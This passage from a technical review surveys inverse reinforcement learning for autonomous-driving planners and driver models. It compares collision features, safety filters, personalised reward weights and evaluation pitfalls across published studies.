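Siebinga and colleagues recommended taking features from research on how people drive, and suggested replacing the distance-based collision feature with one based on time to collision. Time to collision would reverse the result in the example above, because only the gap in the right lane is closing. Time headway would not reverse it, because the car in the left lane is nearer, so the choice between the two time measures matters more than the move from distance to time.

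*Beyond RMSE* (2022) uses time to collision to check driver models rather than to build them. It compares the lane changes of machine-learned models with those in recorded traffic, on the expectation that drivers change lanes more often as the time to collision with the car ahead approaches zero. Average position error, the usual score for such models, does not measure this pattern.

*Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) divides collision avoidance into three features: the shortest time headway to the car in front, the smallest sideways distance to other cars, and the number of time steps in which the car would be in a collision. The planner averages each feature over several predictions of what the surrounding traffic will do. Separating closeness from collision should prevent the failure described above. If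 a driver squeezes into a tight gap, fitting may lower the weights on headway and sideways distance, but the weight on collisions can stay high because the driver has not hit anyone.

Song (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving*, also used the highD recordings to predict cut-ins, in which a driver moves into a small gap and forces the car behind to brake. Song selected situations by time gap and speed difference, and one of the models includes a warning flag for a critical time to collision. The fit keeps every weight between −2 and 2, which stops weights from growing without limit but would not by itself stop a speed weight from taking the wrong sign. The problem of peaks and valleys does not arise because the model compares only two options, cutting in and staying.

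Song's best models were right more than 75% of the time, but a model that always predicted staying in lane would score higher, at about 78.5%. The results for cut-ins alone are more informative. At best, 51% of the predicted cut-ins happened, and the models predicted at most 49% of the cut-ins that occurred. On the first of these measures, random guessing would score about 21.5%, and an earlier model with a hand-built reward scored 4.4%.

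The game theory in the title contributes little to these results. In three of Song's four models, the reward for cutting in does not depend on whether the other driver yields, so the other driver's choice has no effect on the prediction. All four models predict a decision instead of a trajectory, so the results cannot show whether a car using the learned weights would complete the lane change without hitting anything.

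## Weights learned for planners in real vehicles

A planner in a vehicle has to do more with its weights than the simulated drivers in the German motorway test. It compares manoeuvres that last several seconds, keeps replanning as the vehicle moves, and must avoid crashing even if one learned weight is too low. Since 2015, several projects have learned the reward for such a planner from human driving. Most used recordings of real driving, though one used a driving simulator. Their tests range from simulation to traffic on the Las Vegas Strip.

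### Matching one driver's features

In *Learning Driving Styles for Autonomous Vehicles from Demonstration*, Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard (2015) wanted to let people set an automated car's style by driving it themselves. Some passengers like high accelerations while others prefer a relaxed ride, and adjusting every setting by hand is tedious. Their cost function is a weighted sum of features for acceleration, jerk, speed relative to a desired speed, position in the lane and distance to other vehicles. The planner represents each trajectory as a spline, a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces, and adjusts it until its cost stops falling.

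In each round of learning, the planner starts from the situation in a recording and finds the optimal trajectory under the current weights. The algorithm then adjusts each weight according to the difference between that trajectory's features and those of the driver's trajectory. This repeats until the features match.

The full maximum-entropy model compares the driver with an average over all possible trajectories. Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard replaced that average with the single most likely trajectory, which takes much less computation. If a driver leaves a wide gap when overtaking a truck, their method stops learning as soon as the wide overtake is the most likely option, while the full model would keep raising the weights. The overall size of the weights therefore no longer reflects how consistent the driver is.

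The learned cost functions reproduced different driving styles from recordings of real drivers. Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard expected people to differ in traits such as acceleration, distance to other cars and speed during lane changes. In the doctoral thesis *A Hybrid Approach to Automated Driving*, Rosbach (2024) considers the method suitable for highways but hard to extend to towns. Optimising a spline requires features with well-defined slopes, and these are difficult to write for complicated streets.

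### How far apart four drivers were

Menner, Berntorp and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Learning for Human-Adaptive Motion Planning*, measured differences between four people in a driving simulator. Each person drove on an oval track with a target speed of 50 km/h, for 15 minutes with no other cars and 15 minutes in slow traffic. The planner has four requirements: stay in the middle of the lane, hold the target speed, keep accelerations comfortable and keep a distance from other cars. The algorithm learns some details of these requirements, such as the distance, and how much each driver tolerates deviations from them.

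A tolerance acts as an inverse weight. If misses follow a normal distribution with variance $r$, the log-probability of missing a requirement by $v$ is $-v^2/(2r)$ plus a constant, so a smaller $r$ penalises a miss more heavily, as a larger weight would.

| | Driver 1 | Driver 2 | Driver 3 | Driver 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical high sideways acceleration (m/s²) | 2.70 | 1.49 | 7.28 | 2.84 |
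| Minimum distance to other cars (m) | 7.3 | 13.6 | 5.9 | 8.5 |
| Safety time (s) | 4.10 | 7.00 | 3.84 | 5.87 |
| Tolerance for missing the target speed (variance) | 10.9 | 25.7 | 1.0 | 17.2 |

The distance requirement applies when another car is closer than the minimum distance plus the safety time multiplied by the driver's own speed. At 50 km/h, that is about 59 metres for Driver 3 and 111 metres for Driver 2. These distances are long because the other cars were moving at only about 5 metres per second, so the drivers approached them fast. Driver 3 had professional test-driver training and accounts for much of the spread, but even among the other three drivers, sideways acceleration varies by a factor of almost two.

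Menner and colleagues then ran the planner with each person's settings. The versions for Drivers 1, 2 and 4 took the bends at 9.5, 7 and 8 metres per second, as their drivers had. All four versions followed the lane centre more closely than the people did, so they did not reproduce some human habits, even though the algorithm had fitted the tolerance for them.

### A planner that lists its alternatives

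In *Driving with Style*, Rosbach, James and colleagues (2019) at Volkswagen used a planner that does not need slopes. From the car's current state, it tries many combinations of acceleration and steering, calculates where each would lead, and repeats the process from there. To stop the number of branches from growing too large, it discards redundant states with a low reward after each step. This produces about 4,000 trajectories, which include staying in the lane, changing lane, swerving and emergency stops. The car follows the trajectory with the highest reward among those that meet fixed constraints.

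The main computational problem of the maximum-entropy model is the sum over every possible trajectory. Rosbach and colleagues summed instead over the 4,000 or so trajectories on the list, which a computer can do quickly. Levine and Koltun's approximation considers only slight variations of what the driver did, whereas the Volkswagen list also contains manoeuvres the driver rejected. The fit can therefore use the fact that someone stayed in the lane when they could have swerved.

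The recorded human trajectory never exactly matches one on the list, so the algorithm measures how far each listed trajectory lies from it in position and heading, counting later moments less. The closest ones serve as the demonstrations. If even the closest is too far away, the algorithm skips that planning cycle.

The list also depends on the weights used during the search, because they decide which branches survive. Rosbach and colleagues ran the planner once with random weights and once with weights from an expert. The demonstrations on the lists produced with the expert's weights were on average 7% closer to the human's driving. Once the lists exist, learning doesn't require running the planner again, so the method takes much less computation than replanning after every change of weights.

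The reward has 12 features. Seven describe the car's motion: acceleration and jerk, each measured along and across the road, difference from the target speed, heading at the end of the trajectory, and creeping, which penalises very slow movement where a full stop would be better. The other five describe the road: lane centre, kerbs, direction, preferred lane, and areas such as zebra crossings. None describes other vehicles, because the team recorded static scenes and switched off object recognition. The results therefore don't apply to collision avoidance, the feature that failed in the motorway test.

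### Learned against expert-tuned weights

A motion planning expert at Volkswagen tuned one set of weights for general driving. Rosbach and colleagues' algorithm learned separate weights for straight and curvy roads, starting from either the expert's weights or random ones. The researchers then played back recordings of other stretches of road and measured how far the planner's chosen trajectory was from the human driver's. The straight test covered 944 planning cycles and the curvy one 369.

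| Starting weights | Road | Reduction in average distance from human driving |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Straight | 73% |
| Random | Curvy | 43% |
| Expert-tuned | Straight | 22% |
| Expert-tuned | Curvy | 4% |

Each percentage is relative to the starting weights. The reductions in the first two rows are large mostly because random weights perform so badly. The last two rows compare learned weights with expert-chosen ones, and the gain is moderate on straight roads and very small on curvy ones. Learning also made the distance vary less from one planning cycle to the next.

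The comparison favours the algorithm in two ways. The expert had to choose one set of weights for all roads, while the algorithm could learn different weights for different kinds of road. The score was also closely related to what the algorithm was fitting, whereas the expert may have been willing to depart from human driving to make the ride more cautious or comfortable. A fairer test would let the expert choose separate weights for straight roads and bends, and ask passengers to judge the rides.

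Rosbach also favours automation because an expert can tune a short list of features but may have to start again if the features or the vehicle change. He explains that the tests compare trajectories rather than weights because different weights can produce the same best trajectory, and their overall size often grows during training.

Since weights suited to a straight road can be wrong in a bend, the next step was to let them change while driving. In *Driving Style Encoder*, Rosbach, James and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to predict new weights for each planning cycle. The network did about as well as separate sets of weights tuned with advance knowledge of the situation. According to Rosbach, it learned from only 15 minutes of driving in Hamburg, though this produced about 5,000 planning cycles with 5,000 trajectories each. Constant weights worked best for simply following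 a lane.

### What DriveIRL learned

Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022), in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, went further and learned how each feature should affect the reward. DriveIRL, their planner from the self-driving company Motional, generates 50 to 150 trajectories, removes the unsafe ones, and scores the rest with a neural network. The designers wrote the rules for generating trajectories by hand. Each trajectory brakes or accelerates at a constant rate, from −5.0 to 1.5 metres per second squared. Every trajectory also returns to the centre of the lane, so the network mainly has to learn when to slow down and when to speed up.

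Its six inputs are still the designers' choice:

- time to collision
- the gap to the vehicle ahead and the speeds of both vehicles
- maximum jerk
- maximum sideways acceleration
- the car's path over the past second joined to the proposed one, which reveals abrupt changes
- how well the trajectory keeps to the speed limit

In the other planners, a designer also writes the formula that turns time to collision into a penalty. DriveIRL learns that step. Its network, which has about 88,700 parameters in total, converts each input into a score between −1 and 1, taking the other inputs into account. The reward is a weighted sum of the six scores. Learning this step could avoid a badly shaped feature like the one Siebinga and colleagues traced their crashes to, but it makes the final weights hard to interpret, because the score each weight multiplies changes with the situation.

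The training data came from about 556 hours of skilled driving in Las Vegas, without lane changes. As at Volkswagen, the candidate closest to the human's trajectory counts as the human's choice. To put more weight on moments that the network predicts poorly, the training multiplies the usual penalty by $(1-P)^2$, where $P$ is the probability the network gives to the human's choice. The multiplier is 0.01 when $P$ is 0.9 and 0.81 when $P$ is 0.1, so the many easy moments on an open road do not outweigh the few difficult ones.

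Phan-Minh and colleagues removed one input at a time and tested each version in 1,000 simulated scenarios. Without time to collision, the collision rate rose from 0.1% to 5.5%. Without the car's recent path, the comfort score fell from 0.84 to 0.70. A version in which a simpler network scored each input separately had a collision rate of 1.8%. This suggests that a sum of independent terms misses something about following traffic, though the simpler network may explain part of the rise.

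The choice of demonstration also mattered. The candidate closest to a safe human trajectory can be unsafe, for example if it brakes slightly later. When the researchers allowed such candidates as demonstrations, the collision rate was 3.6%.

### The safety filter and the road tests

DriveIRL's safety filter rejects unsafe trajectories before the network scores the rest, so the learned reward cannot override it. The filter assumes that every other vehicle brakes at 3.5 metres per second squared. It then checks what would happen if the automated car followed the candidate trajectory for one second and then braked at 2.5 metres per second squared, with a limit on jerk. The candidate fails if the gap to the vehicle ahead ever falls below 1.5 metres. If the assumptions hold, a car that always passes this check always has a safe way to stop.

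Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 15 metres per second. The one ahead would stop in about 32 metres. The automated car would cover 15 metres in the first second and about 50 more while braking, because the jerk limit delays full braking. It therefore needs a gap of about 35 metres, or 2.3 seconds, to continue at its present speed. This means the filter affects ordinary following as well as emergencies.

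In 3,000 simulated test scenarios, adding the filter reduced the collision rate from 0.3% to 0.1% and tailgating from 1.7% to 0.6%. Comfort and progress each fell slightly. The other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and could not react, so a real driver behind the car might have avoided some of the collisions.

On the Las Vegas Strip, the car without the filter drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles. The safety driver took over in zones where the rules required it, and twice because the car behaved badly. With the filter, the car drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the driver took over only in the required zones. These drives show that a planner with a learned reward can handle dense traffic with cut-ins and hotel entrances, but they are too short to measure the filter's effect. Even if the filter made no difference, both cases of bad behavior would have happened in the unfiltered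 miles about 31% of the time.

In *TreeIRL*, a later project at Motional, Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025) traced some of DriveIRL's problems to its list of candidates. Most candidates braked or accelerated too much for the situation, and sometimes the filter rejected all of them. TreeIRL generates candidates with a tree search, which simulates sequences of actions and spends more time on the promising ones. A network trained on 1,360 hours of expert driving then picks the most human-like candidate. Motional tested TreeIRL and competing planners on more than 500 miles of real roads, and TreeIRL had the best overall balance of safety, progress, comfort and human-likeness. Because the search finds safe options, the learned reward has a narrower role than in DriveIRL and mostly affects how smoothly the car drives.

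### Weights tested on people outside the data

*Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* tests whether weights learned from some people also fit others. Ten pairs of acquaintances drove single-seat electric vehicles side by side around an indoor corridor while talking. Half of the 409 minutes of driving had cones in the way. The researchers drew 900 samples from the recordings and took a quarter of them from slow moments, because the drivers were nearly always cruising and a fit without slow moments would not have learned that standing still is a bad choice.

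Every feature except progress measures the departure from a preferred value, such as a separation of about 1.4 metres. The researchers divided each feature by its typical size so that equal weights mean equal influence. They used the partner's recorded path during fitting because a wrong prediction of that path would have distorted the weights.

They then refitted the weights ten times, leaving out a different pair each time, and scored each fit on the missing pair. Splitting the samples at random would have been an easier test, because the same people would have been in both the fitting and test data.

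| Weights | Mean log-likelihood | Typical probability of the driver's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | −4.774 | 0.8% |
| Equal | −3.786 | 2.3% |
| Fitted to all pairs | −3.346 | 3.5% |
| Fitted without the pair being scored | −3.360 | 3.5% |

The last column is $e$ raised to the power of the log-likelihood. The probabilities are low because the planner offered roughly 118 candidates at a time, many of them nearly identical. On the held-out pairs, the driver's choice had an average normalised rank of 0.898, where 1 is the best candidate and 0.5 is chance, so about a tenth of the candidates still scored better. The rank ranged from 0.848 on the worst pair to 0.934 on the best.

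With equal weights, the model achieves 69% of the fitted model's improvement over chance in log-likelihood. Most of the predictive power therefore comes from the choice of features and their preferred values. Fitting the weights supplies the rest, but some of that gain may come from scaling all the weights together, which changes how concentrated the predicted probabilities are but not the relative importance of the features.

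The fit was almost as good when predicting a new pair, so it did not simply reflect the habits of particular people. This is useful to a manufacturer that wants one default setting. The researchers did not test whether weights learned separately for each pair would fit better.

### Why the researchers changed the fitted weights

Despite these scores, the researchers changed several of the fitted weights for use in the planner, because the fit evaluates each moment separately and cannot detect problems that build up over a drive. Their examples are the two vehicles swapping sides and a vehicle spinning in place.

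Every sample starts from where a human driver had put the vehicle, and human drivers keep correcting themselves, whereas the planner has to start from wherever its own last decision left the vehicle. If a weight is slightly too low and the vehicle drifts 3 centimetres sideways each second, the error hardly affects any single choice, but after 30 seconds the vehicle is 90 centimetres off, more than a third of the corridor's width.

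The largest weight in the final planner is 6.00, for position across the path. Speed has a weight of 3.00, as does heading relative to the lane, and separation has 2.00. The other four are 0.53 for the partner's bearing, 1.05 for acceleration, 1.91 for distance from the path and 0.95 for progress. The round numbers were probably set by hand. Strong weights on position and heading would counteract swapping sides and spinning, the faults that fitting had not addressed. The log-likelihoods in the table are for the fitted weights, so they are not evidence for the final planner.

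The researchers also overrode one fitted preference. The drivers' median speeds implied a preferred speed of 1.09 metres per second on straight sections, but a limiter had capped the vehicles at 1.24. The researchers could not tell from the data how fast people would have liked to go, so the planner uses 1.24.

The Volkswagen tests were vulnerable to the same problem, because during training the playback returned the car to the human's position after every planning cycle. DriveIRL addressed it by randomly shifting the car's starting position during training, typically by 0.8 metres sideways and 1.2 metres along the road, so that the network learned to recover from errors. Without these shifts, tailgating in simulation rose from 1.5% to 5.5%.

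In simulation, the final side-by-side planner matched the drivers' speed but not their spacing. People switched every few seconds between riding close together on a diagonal and riding further apart, level with each other. The planner kept a constant sideways distance of about 1.16 metres, between those two spacings. Changing the weights would not fix this, because the separation feature has only one preferred value.

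### Rules that no weight can override

The side-by-side planner has a safety layer similar to DriveIRL's. A vehicle carries out a motion only if its whole body stays clear of walls and objects for the first half second and it could then brake to a stop without touching anything. If no candidate motion passes, the vehicle stops. In 48 simulated runs, no vehicle entered a wall or a cone.

*Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* includes its safety limit in the cost function. The language model can change an ordinary weight on collision risk, but a very large fixed penalty applies whenever the probability of a collision exceeds 5%. Because the limit is a penalty and not a hard constraint, the planner still chooses a trajectory when every available one exceeds the limit.

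Other work suggests that a planner can avoid collisions in some conditions using only a learned reward. Rosbach describes a later planner that drove among other vehicles on a simulated oval course without any collision check. A network adjusted the reward weights as the planner drove, and the trajectories with the highest reward were the ones that avoided collisions.

A fixed rule still depends on its input data. During development, the side-by-side vehicles measured clearance from the obstacle points nearest their centre. At a corner, this method showed free space for a vehicle that was already inside a wall. At another stage, obstacle data waited in a queue for several seconds, and the vehicles drove into cones that were missing from the planner's data. The researchers found this fault only by comparing the vehicles' paths with the true positions of the cones, because the planner's own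 data showed no contact.

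## Separate reward functions for separate drivers in recorded traffic

The side-by-side planner used one set of weights for everyone. Other researchers have fitted separate weights to recordings of ordinary traffic, with one reward function per driver or per group of similar drivers. Separate weights can describe drivers with different preferences, but each set is fitted to less data, so it is more likely to reflect chance events in the recording.

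### One reward per driver on US Highway 101

Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fitted reward weights to individual drivers in a public recording of morning traffic on a 640-metre stretch of motorway with five main lanes. They assumed that a driver imagines several manoeuvres, predicts how each would turn out, and is more likely to pick the better ones, so their program generates up to 33 five-second candidate trajectories for each scene. Each candidate stays in its lane or moves one lane left or right, and ends at one of 11 speeds, from 5 metres per second below the starting speed to 5 above it.

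The other cars follow their recorded paths until a candidate would put the driver's car too close in front of one of them. That car then slows down according to the intelligent driver model, a standard formula for following the car ahead, and the cars behind it may have to slow down too. Without this step, many reasonable lane changes would end in a simulated crash with a car that would have made room in real traffic.

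The reward has eight features:

- speed
- forward acceleration, sideways acceleration and forward jerk
- front risk and rear risk, each equal to $e^{-h}$, where $h$ is the time headway in seconds
- collision, with a fixed weight of −10
- the total braking that the manoeuvre causes among other cars

Front risk is 0.37 at a headway of one second, 0.14 at two seconds and 0.05 at three, so it matters mostly at short gaps. Huang and colleagues divided each feature by its largest value in the data to make the weights comparable. They fixed the collision weight because this gave more accurate predictions than learning it. Fixing it also prevents the failure in the German motorway test, where fitting to tight lane changes lowered the collision weight. No feature measures lane position, so the weights don't measure how much drivers care about lane centring.

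Each vehicle stays in view for 50 to 70 seconds. Huang and colleagues cut each track into 50 windows of five seconds, fitted the weights to 35 of them chosen at random, and tested the result on the other 15. They did this for 100 vehicles, half of which changed lane. For comparison, they fitted one general reward to 150 windows from 20 vehicles and tested that on the same 15 windows per vehicle. The error is the distance between the car's true position after five seconds and the nearest end point among the model's three most likely candidates.

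| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
| Personal weights | 2.07 m |
| General weights | 2.68 m |
| Intelligent driver model with a lane-change rule | 4.50 m |
| Constant speed | 4.99 m |

Personal weights reduced the error by 23% compared with general weights, a statistically significant difference. The comparison with the last two models is less informative because they produced one prediction each, while the reward models produced three.

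Huang and colleagues describe the weights through example drivers and do not report the spread across all 100 drivers. Most drivers put a high weight on front and rear risk, while the weights on speed, comfort and the effect on other cars varied. One driver, who weighted speed above comfort, moved right to overtake, and the model had assigned that choice a probability of nearly 75%. Another, whose largest weights were on comfort, stayed in lane although the left lane was faster, and the model had assigned that choice a probability of 88%.

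### Test windows that overlap the training windows

The 50 five-second windows total 250 seconds, but the track lasts only about 60, so neighbouring windows start about 1.1 seconds apart and share almost four seconds of driving. With 35 of the 50 windows used for training, a typical test window has about a 92% chance of having at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. The test shows that the personal weights suit that minute of driving, but not whether they would suit the same person on another day.

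The general model learned from 20 vehicles and predicted 100, so it rarely had this advantage. Some of the 0.6-metre difference may come from the overlap. A stricter test would fit the weights to the first half-minute of each track and predict the second half.

Two of Huang and colleagues' other results suggest that the personal weights partly reflect the driver's circumstances. When they removed the feature for how much a driver makes other cars brake, the general model's error rose from 2.68 to 3.41 metres, but the personal model's rose only from 2.07 to 2.20. Weights refitted for every track can partly make up for a missing feature, since one minute of driving contains little variety. When they replaced the recorded movements of other cars with forecasts, the personal model's error rose to 2.32 metres and the general model's only to 2.72. A planner on the road has to rely on forecasts,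 so the gain from personal weights is likely to be closer to 0.4 metres than 0.6.

### How the list of candidates affects the weights

The weights learned by any method that compares a driver with a list of sampled trajectories depend on which trajectories are on the list. Suppose braking and keeping a steady speed have the same reward, but the list contains nine nearly identical braking trajectories and one steady one. The maximum-entropy model then gives braking a probability of 90%. If a driver keeps a steady speed half the time, the fit will exaggerate the weight on braking, making it look like a strong dislike.

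In *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2020) correct for uneven sampling by dividing the range of feature values into bins and resampling until each bin holds roughly the same number of trajectories. Their sampler first finds paths that avoid collisions and smooths them into paths a car could follow. For each path, it then computes the fastest speed profile within the car's physical limits and adds variations around it. Where two cars meet, it does this separately for yielding and for going first, so the samples include both decisions.

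Wu and colleagues tested their method on roundabout traffic, with 113 trajectories of cars driving freely and 233 pairs in which one car merged near another. It predicted drivers' behavior more accurately than Levine and Koltun's local approximation and a method that uses only the best trajectory. But they fitted one reward function to all the drivers in each scenario, and they noted that the result is essentially an average over those drivers.

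### One reward for drivers who want different things

A single reward function fitted to all drivers may describe none of them. If half the drivers on a road prefer a headway of one second and the other half prefer three, a reward with a single preferred headway will settle near two seconds.

In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, Koev (2026) tested a more extreme mixture on a simulated intersection. Koev trained three artificial drivers: an egoistic one that counts only its own progress, an altruistic one that counts only its effect on other cars, and a prosocial one that weights the two equally. Koev then fitted a single reward to equal amounts of driving from all three.

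| Driver | Arrived | Collided | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egoistic | 70% | 29% | 1% |
| Prosocial | 54% | 25% | 21% |
| Altruistic | 0% | 29% | 71% |
| Fitted to the mixture | 23.6% | 18.0% | 58.4% |

Picking one of the three drivers at random for each trip would get the car across 41% of the time. The fitted driver got across in 23.6% of trips and spent about half its time standing still, so it was more hesitant than an average of the three. In Koev's remedy, the designer specifies the desired balance between the car's own progress and its effect on others, and the fit penalises rewards that depart from that balance. With a prosocial target and the same mixed data, the car arrived 46% of the time and collided 23% of the time.

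The three artificial drivers differ from one another far more than most people do, and the altruist is unrealistic because it never gets across an intersection. Koev also used a neural network instead of weights on named features. The experiment shows that a single reward can fail badly on a mixed population, but it does not measure how much worse a single reward performs than separate ones in ordinary traffic.

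### Grouping roundabout trajectories by their features

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Expressing Diverse Human Driving Behavior with Probabilistic Rewards and Online Inference*, looked for groups of drivers in recordings of two roundabouts, one in Germany and one in the United States. They chose 270 trajectories in which the driver had little interaction with other cars, and used 210 for training and 60 for testing. The reward's three features are the average squared difference from a desired speed, the average squared acceleration and the average squared jerk, all measured along the road. The desired speed depends on the road's curvature and is set to give a sideways acceleration of 1.8 metres per second squared, so it is about 6 metres per second in a bend with a radius of 20 metres.

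The method has four steps:

1. Calculate the three feature values for every training trajectory, which makes each trajectory a point in a three-dimensional space.
2. Fit three overlapping bell-shaped clouds to the points, and assign each trajectory to the most probable cloud.
3. Fit one reward to each group, using Levine and Koltun's method.
4. For a new driver, calculate the features of the driving seen so far, choose the matching group, and use its reward to predict what the driver does next.

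Sun and colleagues also tried a version without fixed groups. It fits separate reward weights to each training trajectory, then predicts a new driver's behavior using an average of the weights from the most similar trajectories, with more similar ones counting more.

| Method | Average prediction error |
|---|---|
| One reward for all | 9.91 m |
| Three groups | 8.67 m |
| 19 most similar trajectories | 6.46 m |

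Using three groups reduced the error by 13%, and using similar trajectories reduced it by 35%. The 35% figure is slightly optimistic because it comes from the number of neighbours that worked best. Even with that reduction, the average error was more than a car's length.

The gains were much larger with artificial data. Sun and colleagues generated 2,000 trajectories from two groups of known weights, and grouping cut the error by more than 80%. Using only the most similar trajectory gave the best predictions on this data, and adding more made them worse. On the roundabout data, adding more similar trajectories reduced the error. Sun and colleagues attributed this to measurement noise and sparse data, so weights fitted to a single pass through a roundabout are evidently too noisy to use alone.

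To test whether the groups made sense to people, the researchers showed 60 videos to ten students who knew the field. The students chose whether the driver was keeping to a desired speed, minimising acceleration or showing no preference, and their answers matched the groups well. But the videos showed driving generated from the learned rewards, so the students confirmed only that each reward produces a recognisable style, which is a weaker result than recognising that style in the recorded drivers. In a second test, the same students compared simulated driving with the real trajectory, and the results favoured both new methods over the single reward.

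Grouping by features assumes that similar feature values come from similar weights. This is reasonable if everyone faces the same situation, but a simplified example shows what happens when they don't. Suppose a driver below the desired speed chooses one acceleration for the next second. The cost is the squared remaining shortfall plus $c$ times the squared acceleration, so the best acceleration is the starting shortfall divided by $1 + c$. Driver A has $c = 1$, and driver B, who dislikes acceleration more, has $c = 3$.

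| Driver | Starting shortfall (m/s) | Acceleration (m/s²) | Squared remaining shortfall | Squared acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 9.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 1 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.06 |

The second and fourth rows have the most similar features. They come from different drivers who both started close to their desired speed. A grouping algorithm would put these two trajectories together and separate each from the same driver's other trajectory. Sun and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving out drivers who interacted with others and adjusting the desired speed for bends. They could not remove it, because a driver who enters the roundabout from a standstill will have different features from one who rolls in.

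### Weights for cautious, normal and aggressive drivers

In *HAD-Gen*, Wang, Kong and colleagues (2025) used drone recordings of motorway traffic and grouped vehicles by the share of time each spent at low, medium and high risk, based on time headway and inverse time to collision. This gave 2,297 cautious vehicles, 7,776 normal ones and only 7 aggressive ones. They then fitted one maximum-entropy reward to each group, comparing the human trajectories with sampled curves much as Huang and colleagues did, and published each group's weight for every feature. A positive weight means that more of the feature makes a trajectory more likely.

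| Feature | Cautious | Normal | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | −2.86 | −1.36 | −4.41 |
| Forward acceleration | −1.18 | −0.64 | −2.85 |
| Sideways acceleration | 2.90 | 4.49 | 10.10 |
| Forward jerk | −2.82 | −3.28 | 6.19 |
| Headway to the car in front | 0.17 | −0.52 | −1.30 |
| Headway of the car behind | −0.02 | 0.29 | 1.58 |
| Distance from lane centre | 1.98 | 1.38 | 7.46 |
| Rate of change of that distance | −3.75 | −2.80 | −8.43 |
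| Left lane available | 0.13 | −0.12 | 0.14 |
| Right lane available | 0.26 | 0.45 | 2.84 |

Wang and colleagues concluded from these weights that aggressive drivers change lane abruptly, drive away from the lane centre and accept more risk when following another car. But the aggressive group's weight vector is about 2.7 times as long as that of either other group. Dividing its weights by 2.7 gives 3.7 for sideways acceleration and −0.5 for headway, neither of which is more extreme than in the normal group. Two differences remain, both based on seven vehicles. The weight on jerk has the opposite sign, and the weight on distance from the lane centre is about twice that of the normal group.

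The weights in the cautious and normal columns have almost the same overall size, so they can be compared directly. The speed weight is about twice as negative for cautious drivers as for normal drivers. Cautious drivers also favour longer headways, while normal drivers favour shorter ones. This headway difference is partly due to how the vehicles were grouped, since headway was one of the criteria.

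Some learned weights have odd signs in all three groups. Taken literally, they mean that drivers enjoy sideways acceleration and being away from the lane centre, and would rather go slowly. The smoothness of the candidate curves may be part of the reason. Recorded human driving contains small corrections and measurement noise, so people can appear to seek out sideways acceleration simply because the alternatives contain less of it. Huang and colleagues found a similar mismatch with jerk and replaced each human track with a smooth curve before fitting.

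Wang and colleagues also trained simulated drivers on each group's reward. The aggressive drivers followed more closely, with a median headway below two seconds. The cautious and normal drivers, whose groups had plenty of data, both had a median headway of about two seconds and a median minimum distance of about 50 metres, so separate rewards made little difference to their typical spacing. Simulated speeds peaked at about 40 metres per second, compared with 35 in the recordings, even though every group's reward had a negative weight on speed.

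### Car-following models for individual drivers

A reward function for following another car in a single lane needs only a few features, and drivers follow other cars many times a day. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2018), in *Car-following method based on inverse reinforcement learning for autonomous vehicle decision-making*, derived a reward function for each driver in their data. Adaptive cruise control keeps a set distance from the car ahead, and Zhao, Wang and colleagues, in *Personalized Car Following for Autonomous Driving with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, designed a version to learn its owner's preferences from past driving.

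Two drivers can have different reward functions with the same weights. Ozkan and Ma (2021), in *Personalized Adaptive Cruise Control and Impacts on Mixed Traffic*, fitted a four-feature cost function to two drivers, using three trajectories from each for training and one for testing.

| Feature | Driver 1 | Driver 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | 0.989 | 0.970 |
| Difference from desired speed | 0.064 | 0.055 |
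| Difference from the leader's speed | 0.962 | 0.867 |
| Difference from desired gap | 0.112 | 0.132 |

These weights differ by 2% to 18%, and with three trajectories per driver it is hard to tell whether the differences are real, though Ozkan and Ma considered them clear evidence of different preferences. The two cruise controls still drove quite differently. In a simulated line of five cars, the average gap was 25.8 metres with Driver 1's settings and 21.4 metres with Driver 2's. The three cars behind the automated one used identical settings in both runs. If their gaps barely changed, the automated car's gap must have been roughly 18 metres shorter with Driver 2's settings.

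The likely cause is the way Ozkan and Ma defined the distance feature. They calculated each driver's desired gap from the shortest headway that the driver had kept in the recordings, so the feature already included much of the personal difference before any weight was learned. Someone comparing only the weights would conclude that the two drivers were nearly the same.

### Many sets of weights for one driver

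Ozkan, Rocque and Ma (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Based Stochastic Driver Behavior Learning*, learned a distribution of reward weights for one person. That person drove each of nine car-following scenarios 30 times in a driving simulator, and their speed and acceleration varied between runs of the same scenario.

The researchers fitted separate weights to every three seconds of driving, then fitted a joint probability distribution that describes how the weights vary together. To simulate the driver, the program draws weights at random from this distribution and finds the best trajectory for them. The features depend on whether the driver is following steadily, following unsteadily or driving freely.

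In the test runs, the average speed error was 1.43 metres per second, compared with 1.88 for the researchers' earlier model with a single cost function. The acceleration error fell from 0.77 to 0.56 metres per second squared. Part of the gain may come from using different features in different conditions. This driver produced a wide range of weights in repeated scenarios, so it is hard to treat the weights from one short trajectory as a fixed trait of a person.

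### Predicting a driver's group from a few trips

Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2022), in *A Study on Learning and Simulating Personalized Car-Following Driving Style*, used data from instrumented cars that people drove in everyday traffic around Ann Arbor, Michigan. The same cars appear repeatedly in the data, and the researchers assumed that each car had one driver. They extracted episodes in which a car followed another vehicle for at least 30 seconds, then fitted a separate reward function to each of 42 drivers, who had between 11 and 60 episodes each.

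The reward is a table with 25 weights, one for each combination of five speed ranges and five distance ranges. A high weight means the driver likes that combination. The ranges are so coarse that a tailgater and a fairly relaxed driver can receive the same description. At 30 metres per second, for example, the range from 24 to 48 metres covers headways from 0.8 to 1.6 seconds.

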